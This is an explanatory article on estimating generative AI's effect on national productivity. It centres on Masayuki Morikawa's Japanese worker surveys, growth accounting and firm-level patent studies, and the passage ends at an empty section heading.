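# Early evidence on AI and productivity in national economies: the Japanese estimates and the problem of attributing growth to AI

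## What productivity is, and what it would mean for AI to raise it

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to the work, equipment and other resources it uses. Over the long run, it largely determines how fast living standards can rise, because people can add only so many hours of work. Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, spread quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists have since tried to find out whether and by how much it has raised productivity in whole countries.

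AI's gains on single tasks are often large. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, report improvements of 10 to 65% in studies of work such as coding, consulting and professional writing. These gains do not necessarily raise a country's productivity to match. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that a programmer who writes code 10% faster does not make the firm 10% more productive if the delays are elsewhere. US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge the effect on national productivity growth to be small so far. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is a little more hopeful. Its *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026)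 describes recent figures as possible "early, tentative signals" of an effect. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity come in different units, so comparing them requires a few definitions.

### Output, hours and value added

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Real output is the quantity of goods and services, with price changes taken out. If a bakery's sales rise by 5% and its prices by 3%, its real output has grown by about 2%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts hours worked by the self-employed and unpaid family workers but excludes paid holidays, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of its methods handbook.

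Statisticians measure a whole economy's output as value added, which is the value of what firms sell minus the energy, materials and services they buy from other firms to produce it. Without the subtraction, they would count flour once at the mill and again in the bread. Value added across all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP).

Because value added is output minus the cost of purchased inputs, gains from AI can be recorded outside the industry that uses it. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI subscription and, with nothing else changed, sells an extra $130 of advice. Its value added rises by $30. The other $100 is revenue for the AI company, and if that company is abroad, it adds to another country's GDP. Soto and colleagues list this spread of gains across industries among the reasons AI's contribution is hard to measure.

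### Total factor productivity and growth accounting

Output per hour can rise because workers have more machines, because the workers themselves are more skilled, or because people have found a better way to use the same machines and skills. Growth accounting is the method for telling these apart. Robert Solow set it out in 1957, starting from a production function:

Q = A × f(K, L)

Q is value added, K is capital (buildings, machines, software) and L is labour. The function f turns capital and labour into output, and A is the state of technology. Buying more machines raises K. A better way of working raises A, so the same people and machines produce more. A diagram in *AI and the Economy* (2026) shows AI bought as additional capital moving the economy along its production curve, and AI that raises A lifting the whole curve.

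The growth of A is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth left over after growth in labour and capital has its due. In Solow's model, output grows by TFP growth plus the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income. Subtract the growth of hours from both sides and the result is an equation for labour productivity:

**growth of output per hour = (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × improvement in the workforce) + TFP growth**

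Economists call the first term on the right capital deepening. To measure the workforce term, statisticians at BLS sort workers into 192 groups by age, sex, education and type of employment, and weight each group's hours by its pay. By this measure, the workforce improves when hours shift towards better-paid groups.

In a hypothetical country, capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. In one year its output per hour grows by 2%, its capital per hour by 3%, and the quality of its workforce by 0.5%. Capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points. The better workforce contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. That leaves 2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 points for TFP.

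TFP in this exercise is the growth left over after subtracting the other terms, not something measured directly. It therefore includes new technology, better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources to more productive uses, and every error in the other terms. If the invented country's statisticians had overlooked some equipment, and capital per hour had really grown by 4%, capital deepening would account for 1.6 points and TFP for only 0.1. The weights are approximate too. An input's share of income measures how much output responds to that input only if markets are competitive enough for each input to earn what it adds, and if doubling all inputs doubles output.

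BEA (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, applies the method to American growth from 1997 to 2024. Total value added, as opposed to value added per hour, grew by 2.33% a year. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points of that, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65. Capital accumulation therefore contributed more than TFP, the remainder that people tend to equate with technology, even in a period that included the internet and the smartphone.

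### Where AI can enter the equation

A hospital that buys servers and software to help read scans gives its staff more capital to work with, and any resulting output counts as capital deepening. American national accounts have treated software as an investment since 1999, so a purchased AI program counts as capital, while a subscription counts as a purchased service, like the law firm's. The OECD warns that cloud computing shifts this boundary and may lead statisticians to underestimate investment in AI.

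If the hospital then reorganises its work around the software and treats more patients with the same staff and machines, TFP rises in an industry that *uses* AI. Most people probably mean this kind of gain when they ask whether AI makes a country more productive.

TFP can also rise in the industries that make AI, namely chip design, data-centre operation and model development. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Such progress counts fully as real output only if price indexes treat a better model at an unchanged price as a price cut. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, list these prices among the open measurement problems and add that any error in measuring outputs or inputs ends up in TFP.

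Computers are the obvious precedent, and much of the productivity growth associated with them came from making them. BEA's figures show that between 1997 and 2024, American producers of computers and electronics accounted for over a quarter of the country's TFP growth but about 1.5% of its value added. According to Highfill and Samuels, economists came to agree that making information technology was the main source of TFP growth in the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s, and that making it and investing in it together explained over a quarter of all growth. Economists also agreed that there was little evidence of further spillovers to the firms that used it. If AI repeats the pattern, countries that produce little of it will miss part of the gain, though they can still buy the equipment as it gets cheaper. Gambacorta and colleagues note that the AI supply chain is highly concentrated in a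 few jurisdictions.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), an early attempt to apply this kind of accounting to AI, separates innovation work from the rest of American production. It estimates that AI raises TFP in innovation work and raises the use of intangible capital, meaning assets such as software, data and designs, in the rest of the economy. The two effects are easy to confuse, because a gain that belongs under capital can be counted as TFP when some capital is overlooked, as the equipment was in the invented country, even though the economy itself hasn't changed.

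### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is the percentage by which productivity today is higher than it would be without AI. A growth effect is the number of percentage points AI adds to productivity growth in a year. The table shows another invented country, where output per hour would grow by 1% a year without AI. AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth for three years, then adds nothing.

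| Year | Output per hour without AI | Output per hour with AI | Level effect | Growth effect in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | none | none |
| 1 | 101.0 | 101.5 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 103.0 | 104.6 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 104.1 | 105.6 | 1.5% | none |
| 5 | 105.1 | 106.7 | 1.5% | none |

From year four, growth is back at its old rate of 1%. The country keeps the 1.5% gain, but it gets no further gain unless people use AI more widely or AI improves.

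It is easy to confuse AI's effect on the level of productivity with its effect on the growth rate. Workers who report how much time AI saves them now are describing a level effect. Forecasters usually quote an addition to annual growth over some period, often ten years. An extra half a percentage point a year for ten years raises the level by about 5%. Turning a level effect into a yearly rate requires choosing a starting date, which is a matter of judgement. A 1.5% effect is 0.5 points a year if it built up over three years and 0.75 points a year if it built up over two.

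Half a percentage point a year would be a large contribution to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity in OECD countries grew by 1.2% in 2024. In the United States it grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), so half a point would be nearly a quarter of the total. The effect would also be hard to detect, because annual growth can vary by much more. Japan's labour productivity fell by 1.3% in 2024 and, on the OECD's provisional estimate, rose by about 1.3% in 2025, a swing about five times the size of the effect in the table.

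How long a level effect keeps growing depends on the technology. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely through the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Each improvement or follow-on invention raises the level of productivity again, so the addition to growth can last for many years. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have all three characteristics. With earlier general-purpose technologies, however, measured gains came years after the investment.

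### From hours saved to TFP

Many estimates of AI's effect on productivity start with the working time it saves. Economists convert this saving into a figure for total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying it by labour's share of income, which is a little over half in many estimates.

This follows from the growth-accounting equation. In the earlier example, labour earns 60% of the country's income. If AI lets that country produce the same output with 2% fewer hours and the same equipment, output per hour rises by about 2%. TFP compares output with labour and capital together. Since capital is unchanged, combined inputs fall by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2%, so TFP rises by 1.2%. The remaining 0.8 points of growth in output per hour are capital deepening, because there is now more equipment per hour worked.

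People may instead work the same hours and use the saved time to produce more. Output then rises by 1.2% at first, because the amount of equipment hasn't changed. Once firms have expanded their equipment in proportion to output, the gain reaches 2%. Two researchers can therefore report the same time saving as 1.2% and 2%, and both can be right if they say which kind of productivity they mean and over what period.

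Labour's share varies over time and with the definition used. For the United States, BLS put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026); in early 2000 it was 63.9%. For Japan, the definition makes a large difference. *Labour share* (2026), from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, divides employees' pay by gross national income and gives 46.3% for 2024. That ratio leaves out, among other things, what the self-employed earn by their own work. A broader measure of labour's share of GDP, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices for Japan* (2026), is about 59% for 2023. A 2% saving of labour in Japan would count as a TFP gain of 0.9% with the narrower share and 1.2% with the broader one.

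### The economy without AI

All of this arithmetic depends on knowing what AI did, but nobody can observe the same economy in the same years without AI. If published figures show that output per hour grew by 2% last year, AI could have raised growth, lowered it or left it unchanged. If output per hour would have grown by 1.5% without AI, AI added half a point. If it would have grown by 2% anyway, AI added nothing. If it would have grown by 2.2%, adopting AI has so far reduced growth by 0.2 points on balance.

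Highfill and Samuels note that the American national accounts have no line for AI, so its contribution cannot be read directly from them. Patterns that look like effects of AI may also have come from other changes in the same years. The OECD mentions the rush to digital tools during the Covid-19 pandemic, the growth of trade in services, and the end of "labour hoarding", the practice of keeping staff whom a firm does not currently need. Nine of the 11 American industries that use AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024, but BEA, which published the comparison, expressly declines to say that AI was the reason.

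To estimate how much AI has raised productivity, researchers have to estimate what productivity would have been without it. Some economists subtract the contributions of investment, skills and other known causes from national growth and examine what remains. Others compare industries or countries that use a lot of AI with those that use little, or firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Modellers take the gains from experiments on single tasks and scale them by the share of the economy's work that such tasks make up. Other researchers, as in the Japanese surveys, ask workers how much they use AI and how much more efficient it makes them.

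## The Japanese estimates: asking workers how much AI helps them

Masayuki Morikawa, an economist at Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, has surveyed thousands of Japanese workers each year since 2023 about their use of AI. Morikawa uses the answers to estimate how much higher the country's labour productivity is than it would be without AI. The estimate was about 0.5% in late 2024 and 1.4% in late 2025.

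### From three answers to a national figure

The calculation in Morikawa (2024), *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity*, requires the percentage of workers who use AI in their jobs (the user share), the percentage of a user's work that involves AI (the task share), and how much more efficiently the user does that work with AI than without it (the efficiency gain).

**level effect = user share × average over users of (task share × efficiency gain)**

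If a worker uses AI for 30% of her work and does that part 20% more efficiently, her overall productivity is 0.3 × 20% = 6% higher. If one worker in ten is like her and the rest don't use AI, the country's labour productivity is 0.6% higher than it would be without AI.

The 6% is exact only if she reads the questions in a particular way. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, 12 of them with AI. If "20% more efficient" means 20% more output per hour, those 12 hours of work would take 14.4 hours without AI, and her week would be 42.4 hours, or 6% longer. But she might mean that AI cuts the time by 20%, in which case the 12 hours replace 15 and her gain is 7.5%. Or her 30% might be the share of her week that these tasks took before she had AI. The tasks would then have gone from 12 hours to 10, a gain of 5.3%. Respondents probably differ in how they read the questions, and their answers don't show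 which reading they used.

In October 2024 Morikawa asked people whether they used AI, including generative AI, at work. Those who said yes were then asked, "What percentage of your overall tasks is performed using AI?" They also estimated, as a percentage, how much more efficient AI made those tasks. Morikawa capped this answer at 100% to keep out extreme values, so someone whose hourly output tripled, a gain of 200%, could enter only 100%. The cap probably makes little difference to the average, since only 1.7% of users entered the maximum.

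The respondents were drawn from the more than 2 million people registered with the survey company Rakuten Insight. For the September 2023 survey, Morikawa chose 13,150 workers whose mix of ages and sexes matched the official Employment Status Survey. A year later the company wrote to the 12,763 who were still registered. Of these, 8,633 replied and 8,269 were still in work. People who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with digital tools than the average worker, which would make AI use look more common than it is. The loss of respondents between surveys has the opposite effect, because people in their twenties, who use AI most, made up 15% of the workforce but only 11% of those who answered in 2024.

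Weighting all workers equally gives a level effect of 0.46%. Morikawa prefers to weight the answers by hours or earnings, because AI users tend to work longer hours and earn more than non-users. Weighting by hours gives 0.50%, and weighting by annual earnings gives 0.58%. If pay roughly reflects what a worker adds to output, earnings are the better weight for a figure meant to correspond to GDP, because a 4% gain for someone earning 10 million yen a year adds twice as much to output as the same gain for someone earning 5 million. The published estimate of 0.5–0.6% is the range between the two weighted figures.

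Most of the variation between groups comes from how many people use AI. In October 2024, 21% of workers earning 10 million yen or more used it, compared with 5% of those earning less than 5 million. The earnings-weighted level effect was 1.6% in information and communications, where 24% of workers used AI, and 0.3% in construction, where 5% did. Among users, gains depended little on industry, education or pay.

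### How fast the effect has grown

Morikawa ran another survey in November 2024 with the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Robots on Productivity and Labor Market* (Morikawa, 2025) reports that 11.7% of the 6,947 respondents used AI, well above the 8.3% found a month earlier. The share was higher mainly because of who was in the sample. A third of the respondents worked in machinery manufacturing, which uses a lot of AI but employs only 6% of Japan's workers, and 83% were men. Adjusting for industry, sex and age lowered the user share to 9.3% and the level effect from 0.5% to 0.4%, according to *人工知能の生産性効果* (Morikawa, 2025), a column on AI's productivity effects.

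The latest national survey dates from November 2025. Morikawa (2026) gives the results for 5,680 workers in *経済成長戦略と生産性*, a set of slides on growth strategy.

| Survey | Workers | User share | Task share | Efficiency gain | Effect per user | Level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 8,269 | 8.3% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 0.46% (weighted: 0.5–0.6%) |
| November 2024, as collected | 6,947 | 11.7% | 11.5% | 18.4% | 3.7% | 0.43% (weighted: 0.53%) |
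| November 2024, adjusted | 6,947 | 9.3% | 11.7% | 18.5% | 3.9% | weighted: 0.4% |
| November 2025 | 5,680 | 22.3% | 15.9% | 24.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

How fast AI use grew depends on the starting point. The user share rose 2.7-fold from the October 2024 figure, 2.4-fold from the adjusted November figure and 1.9-fold from the unadjusted one. The adjusted figure best matches the 2025 survey in timing and questions, so it is fair to say that the share more than doubled.

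The 1.4% is the share of workers using AI multiplied by the average effect per user, so the comparable figure for October 2024 is the unweighted 0.46%. By that measure, the level effect tripled in 13 months, almost entirely because more people were using AI.

The two surveys from 2024 show how much such figures can move by chance. Users reported an average efficiency gain of 25.9% in October and 18.5% in November, even after the adjustment, and the effect per user fell from 5.6% to 3.9%. AI did not become a third less useful in a month, so the difference must come from who answered and how they judged their own work. If the users of November 2025 had gained 3.9% each, the level effect would be 0.9% instead of 1.4%.

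### Heavy users and typical users

The table gives an average effect per user of 6.2% for 2025, whereas multiplying the average task share (15.9%) by the average efficiency gain (24.4%) gives 3.9%. The figures differ because Morikawa multiplies each person's two answers before taking the average.

Multiplying the average share of work done with AI by the average gain on that work understates AI's average effect on productivity when people who use AI more also gain more from each use. Suppose one user does 5% of his work with AI and gains 10% on it, so his productivity rises by 0.5%. Another does 35% with AI and gains 40%, so hers rises by 14%. Their average productivity increase is 7.25%, but multiplying their average task share (20%) by their average gain on those tasks (25%) gives only 5%. In the October 2024 data, the averages multiply to 3.9%, while the mean of the individual effects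 is 5.6%. Morikawa's *The impact of artificial intelligence on macroeconomic productivity* attributes this gap to people with larger reported efficiency gains also reporting larger task shares.

The typical user's gain is much smaller than the average. The median effect in November 2025 was 1.5%, and about two-thirds of users used AI for no more than a tenth of their work. If every user had gained the median amount, the level effect would be 0.3%.

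The mean is the right statistic for a national total because a heavy user's extra output counts toward that total as much as anyone else's. But it makes the estimate depend on a few large answers. A respondent who enters 100% for both questions counts as having doubled their productivity. If 13 of the roughly 1,270 AI users in the 2025 survey gave those answers, they would account for one percentage point of the 6.2%.

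### Learning, and who starts first

People who have used AI for longer report larger gains. In October 2024, those who had already been using it a year earlier estimated their overall gain at 7.9%, compared with 4.4% for those who had started since. In the November 2024 survey, which asked people when they had started, the reported gain was 2.4% for those who had started within the past year and 7.2% for those with more than about three years' experience.

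There are two explanations. People may get better at using AI with practice, in which case today's beginners will catch up. Or the people whose jobs suit AI best may have started first (a form of selection), in which case later users will never gain as much and each new group will add less.

Telling these apart requires following the same people over time. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) follows 1,609 workers in Japan's machinery industry who answered surveys in both November 2024 and November 2025. The share who used AI rose from 14.4% to 34.2%.

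| Group of machinery workers | Share of all workers | Task share | Efficiency gain | Effect per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 2024 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| All users, 2025 | 34.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Used AI in both years: 2024 answers | 12.3% | 13.3% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| Used AI in both years: 2025 answers | 12.3% | 17.6% | 25.6% | 6.0% |
| Started by 2025 | 21.9% | 8.1% | 14.9% | 1.9% |
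| Stopped after 2024 (2024 answers) | 2.5% | 6.9% | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Morikawa finds evidence of both learning and selection. Among people who used AI in both years, the average gain rose from 5.3% to 6.0%, which suggests learning. Those who stopped using it had been gaining only 1.7%, and new users started at 1.9%, which suggests selection. However, AI also improved between the two surveys, so these data cannot show whether a worker who got more out of it in 2025 had become more skilled or had a better model. The benefits of further practice presumably shrink over time, whereas the models could keep improving for years.

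The average effect per user fell from 4.6% to 3.4%, even though people who kept using AI were gaining more than before. The many new users gained less, which lowered the average. In the national surveys, the share of workers using AI grew about as fast, so new users should have lowered that average too, but the effect per user rose over the same period. Either the effect changed very differently for workers outside machinery, or the national increase is partly due to the change in respondents.

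For the industry as a whole, the level effect rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. Based on the figures in the table, new users added 21.9% × 1.9% = 0.42 percentage points to the effect. Improvement among continuing users added 12.3% × 0.7 = 0.09 points, and people who stopped using AI reduced it by 0.04 points. The total is slightly above Morikawa's 0.4 because of rounding.

The panel underrepresents young workers. Only 14 of the 1,609 respondents were in their twenties, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Adoption and Productivity Dynamics* (Morikawa 2025), an earlier Japanese version of the study. That age group makes up 15.5% of the industry's workers, so Morikawa's weights count each of the 14 about 18 times. Young workers also tend to report larger gains from AI. The weights seem to affect the estimate a great deal. The unweighted average effect per user was 2.8% among machinery workers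 in the November 2024 survey, while the weighted figure for those who stayed in the panel is 4.6%.

### The projection for the machinery industry

Morikawa expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in machinery over the next several years.

One part comes from people who have yet to start using AI. In the 2025 survey, 18.5% of workers said they expected to begin within five years. They will add 18.5% × 3.4% ÷ 5, or about 0.12 points a year, if they gain as much as the average current user, and 0.07 points if they gain only as much as the newest users.

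The other, larger part comes from improvement among people who already use AI. Continuing users gained 0.7 points in a year, and Morikawa applies that gain to all current users: 34.2% × 0.7 = 0.24 points a year, which the paper rounds up to 0.25.

This second step is doubtful because the 0.7 points come from the 12.3% of workers who used AI in both years. The other 21.9% had only just started, so nobody has yet observed how much they improve. They may well have room to improve, because they use AI for only 8% of their work. But they started with a much smaller gain than the continuing users, and if that is because their jobs suit AI less, they may also improve more slowly. The next table recalculates the projection under different assumptions.

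| Who improves each year | From improvement | Total with new adopters |
|---|---|---|
| All current users, by 0.7 points (Morikawa) | 0.24 points | 0.31–0.36 points |
| All current users, by the same proportion (13% of their present gain) | 0.14 points | 0.21–0.26 points |
| Only those who used AI in both years, by 0.7 points | 0.09 points | 0.16–0.21 points |

The middle row seems the most reasonable of the three. It assumes that everyone learns but that people with smaller gains add less in absolute terms, which gives a projection of a little over 0.2 points a year. Even this assumes that nobody stops using AI, but about one in six of the 2024 users had stopped a year later.

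The projection may also be too low because it assumes that 18.5% of workers will start using AI over five years, or 3.7% a year, when 21.9% started in the past year alone. If workers kept starting at half that pace and gained 1.9% each, they would add about 0.2 percentage points a year instead of 0.07. That pace could not last long, since only 38% of the industry's workers say they ever expect to start, but it could still matter for the next two or three years.

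Morikawa describes the projection as a mechanical calculation that uses two surveys and assumes past trends continue in a straight line. It is best read as a rough indication that the effect is a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

### The national projection

For Japan as a whole, Morikawa expects AI to add about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next several years, or about 0.2 points to TFP growth. In the slides, growth speeds up by only 0.1 points, because Morikawa estimates that AI was already contributing around 0.2 of the 0.3 points. A forecast based on recent growth already includes that contribution, so only the 0.1 should be added to it.

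The past contribution of 0.2 points a year depends on an assumption about timing. A level effect of 1.4% averages 0.2 points a year only if it built up over about seven years, starting well before ChatGPT. Morikawa's own surveys suggest that most of it is much more recent. The estimated effect rose from 0.46% in October 2024 to 1.4% in November 2025, an increase of 0.9 points in 13 months. On that timing, 0.3 points a year would be a sharp slowdown.

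The 0.9 points is hard to accept as it stands. Morikawa puts Japan's recent productivity growth at less than half a per cent a year, so if that figure were right, productivity would have fallen without AI. Some of the increase is probably noise, like the difference between the two surveys in 2024. The rise in the number of users is much better established. If the effect per user had stayed at 3.9%, that rise would have added about 0.5 points, which is still more than Morikawa's 0.2.

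AI seems to have spread faster than Morikawa expected. In April 2025 Morikawa calculated that people who planned to start using AI would add 1.3% to the level of productivity, on top of the existing 0.4%, and spread this gain over five years for illustration. By November the estimated total gain had already reached 1.4%. The April and November estimates use different weights, but about three-quarters of the five-year gain seems to have arrived in the first year.

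### Adding the effect on research

All the figures so far cover only the time that AI saves people in their current work. AI might also help researchers to invent better products and methods. Research and development is the most common use of AI at work in these surveys, and Morikawa makes a separate estimate for it:

**addition to yearly growth = research spending as a share of output × return on research × improvement in that return**

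A return of 30% means that 100 yen spent on research raises yearly output by 30 yen. If AI improves the return by a tenth, the same 100 yen raises yearly output by 33 yen.

Morikawa's published results from this formula vary widely. The February 2026 slides give 0.6 percentage points a year. *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, a newspaper column from April 2026, gives about 0.1. The July 2026 study of the machinery industry gives 1.2.

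The estimates differ because their inputs differ. Morikawa's December 2025 paper on machinery uses the industry's research spending, about 20% of value added. If that research returns 30% and AI improves the return by a tenth, the gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The July 2026 paper assumes that AI improves the return by a fifth, which doubles the result to 1.2 points. Japan as a whole spends roughly 3.5% of GDP on research, so the same formula with an improvement of a tenth gives about 0.1 points, as in the column. The 0.6 in the slides appears beside results for the whole workforce, but it fits only the machinery industry, and 0.1 is the figure to use for the country.

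The column adds this 0.1 to the 0.1 of acceleration and concludes that AI could raise Japan's productivity growth by about 0.2 points. On these assumptions, AI's total contribution, including what it was already adding, would be about 0.4 points.

Even 0.1 may be too high. It assumes that AI makes all research spending, including laboratories and materials, 10% more productive. That 10% is an illustration, as nobody has measured how far AI improves the return on research. The average AI user reports a gain of 6%, and not every researcher uses AI. The formula also seems to overstate how much research in general contributes to growth. Applied to all of Japan's existing research, it implies 0.035 × 0.3, or about one percentage point of growth a year, roughly twice Japan's actual TFP growth. One likely reason is that much research only replaces products and knowledge that have gone out of date.

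If AI transformed research, an estimated improvement of a tenth would be far too low. Morikawa stresses this uncertainty and calls the slides' figure a "guestimate".

### Can workers judge their own gains?

Morikawa's main defence of the method is that it avoids selection bias. AI users differ from other workers in many ways. In the November 2024 survey, they earned 47% more than non-users, and still 8% more after Morikawa controlled for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. A researcher who compared the output of the two groups might credit AI with an advantage the users already had. Morikawa instead asks each user to compare their work with AI to the same work without it, so differences between people don't affect the comparison.

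The defence works against that problem. But it assumes people know how long their work would have taken without AI, and there is good evidence that they can get this badly wrong.

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

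These programmers were comparing their own work with and without AI, as Morikawa's respondents do. They had just done similar tasks both ways, so they were in a better position to judge than an office worker looking back over a whole year.

The trial was small, its participants knew their software so well that AI could add little, and the tools of early 2025 are now old. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The follow-up weakens the case that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it gives little reason to trust people's estimates of their own speed, which the Japanese figures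 depend on.

Morikawa's machinery survey also allows a check on this method, because it asked similar questions about robots: how much of the workplace's activity involved them and how much labour they saved. By this method, robots raised the industry's labour productivity by 2.3% in 2024 and 1.8% in 2025. Robots are a mature technology, and Morikawa thinks it unlikely that they had become less useful. Morikawa suggests errors in people's subjective judgements and changes of job or workplace as possible causes of the fall. The fall of 0.5 points is slightly larger than the 0.4-point increase that the same panel shows for AI.

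Experimental results make the size of the reported gains somewhat more credible. The slides list a 40% saving of time on writing tasks, a 15% rise in productivity in customer support and a 5% rise among taxi drivers. An average gain of 24% on the tasks for which people choose to use AI is within that range. People presumably choose the tasks where AI helps most, whereas METR assigned tasks at random.

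AI therefore probably helps the average user, but the survey cannot show by how much. Any exaggeration inflates the national figure proportionally. If users' real gains are half what they report, the level effect in 2025 is 0.7% instead of 1.4%. The task share is also a guess. The median answers in the machinery survey were 5% or 10% for the task share and 10% or 15% for the gain, which suggests that many people gave a round number.

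People may also understate their use. AI now comes built into ordinary software, and Morikawa notes that the survey captures only those who know they are using it.

### Costs and missing workers

Morikawa has no data on what AI costs and therefore presents the results as effects on labour productivity, not TFP. The TFP figures are these effects multiplied by labour's share of income, so they do not subtract the cost of AI either.

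The cost of AI could matter for light users. Suppose a firm pays 3,000 yen a month, or 36,000 yen a year, for an AI subscription for an employee who earns 5 million yen a year. If AI makes her 6.2% more productive, the extra work is worth about 310,000 yen at her rate of pay, and the subscription costs about an eighth of that. At the median gain of 1.5%, the extra work is worth 75,000 yen, and the subscription costs nearly half of that. As with the law firm's subscription, this cost is subtracted from the firm's value added.

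The surveys also leave out people who have lost their jobs. The machinery panel includes only those who worked in the industry in both years, and the national surveys include only people in work. If AI has replaced some workers entirely, the surveys don't capture the resulting productivity gain. Suppose a firm of 100 people uses AI to do the work of five of them, lets the five go and produces as much as before. Its output per hour rises by about 5%, but the 95 who remain would report no gain if they don't use AI themselves.

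In that case the surveys understate AI's effect on output per hour in the firm. The effect on the country depends on what happens to the five. If they find no other work, Japan produces no more than before, but in fewer hours. If they move to less productive jobs, their lower output there offsets part of the firm's gain.

There is little sign so far that this has happened on a large scale in Japan. More than 80% of the machinery workers wanted their workplace to use more AI and robots, and nearly three-quarters said their workplace was short of staff. Morikawa infers that people are using the time they save for other tasks. However, these are the views of workers who still had their jobs, and the survey had no question about what they did with the time.

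## Other evidence from Japan: firms, national accounts and forecasts

Company accounts and national statistics offer a check on Morikawa's surveys, which rely on workers judging their own speed, but so far the check is weak. Japanese firms that use or develop AI tend to be more productive, but there is little proof that AI is the cause. An effect as small as the one Morikawa estimates would be hard to see in the national figures, even if it is real.

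### Firms that use AI and firms that develop it

Morikawa has surveyed firms as well as workers, and reports in *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity* (2024) that firms using AI are more productive, pay higher wages and expect faster growth than other firms. Their workers are also more highly educated, which would probably raise productivity and wages even without AI. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused.

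Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, come a little closer to establishing cause by following the same firms from 1994 to 2021. They measure AI by each firm's applications for AI-related patents, which they match to an official survey of Japanese businesses. The patents cover core methods such as neural networks and uses such as image recognition and machine control.

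A simple comparison between firms is unreliable. Firms with more AI patents have higher TFP, but they also have more patents of every other kind. Once Inui and colleagues count the other patents separately, the association turns negative. They attribute this to the close correlation between the two counts and instead compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as better management. This way, doubling a firm's stock of AI patents is associated with about 1% higher TFP, compared with about 0.3% for other patents.

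Firms may still start developing AI because they expect to grow or because business has gone badly, so Inui and colleagues try two more corrections. One allows a separate productivity trend for firms whose early patents resembled those of AI developers, and the result barely changes.

The other correction uses a firm's size, research and patents in 1995 to estimate how likely it was to develop AI later. It then gives more weight to firms that developed AI despite a low estimated likelihood, and to firms that did not despite a high one, which makes the two groups more alike. With these weights, productivity dips before a firm develops AI and recovers afterwards. The dip could come from the disruption of reorganising for a new technology, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. It could also mean that firms turn to AI after a period of poor performance. Inui and colleagues cannot tell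 which, and they make no causal claim.

The recovery is also only about as large as the dip. The coefficient on AI patents starts at −0.028 and then rises by 0.031, to about zero. The evidence for a lasting gain therefore comes from the other estimates.

Inui and colleagues conclude that the association is stronger in large firms and in firms that were already productive. The table shows, for each third of an industry's firms, how much higher TFP is when a firm's stock of AI patents doubles.

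| Third of firms | Ranked by size | Ranked by earlier productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Middle | 0.8%* | 1.4% |
| Bottom | −0.7%* | 0.7%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The association is clearest in large firms, which are more likely to have the data and specialists that AI requires. It isn't necessarily largest there, because the margins of error for the three size groups overlap. The estimates for small firms are imprecise because these firms file few AI patents. When firms are ranked by productivity, the middle third has the highest figure, which fits the conclusion less well.

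Patent counts also leave out firms that use AI without developing it, such as an accountant's office that subscribes to a chatbot. Between 2015 and 2020, Japanese information-service firms applied for 3,967 AI patents, restaurants for one and hotels for none. Morikawa's surveys count users in every industry, and most of the growth in use they record came after 2021, when the patent study's data end.

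Patents may become an even poorer guide to AI use as AI services improve. Nagaoka (2026), in *Comments on “Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity”*, notes that a firm may no longer need to do its own research or patenting when it can buy a suitable service from an AI company. Kim and Motohashi (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of AI Use and Its Business Impact*, avoid this problem by asking firms directly about their use of AI and the staff, data and organisation that support it. However, they measure success by the benefit to the business rather than by the change in output per hour.

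### How many firms use AI

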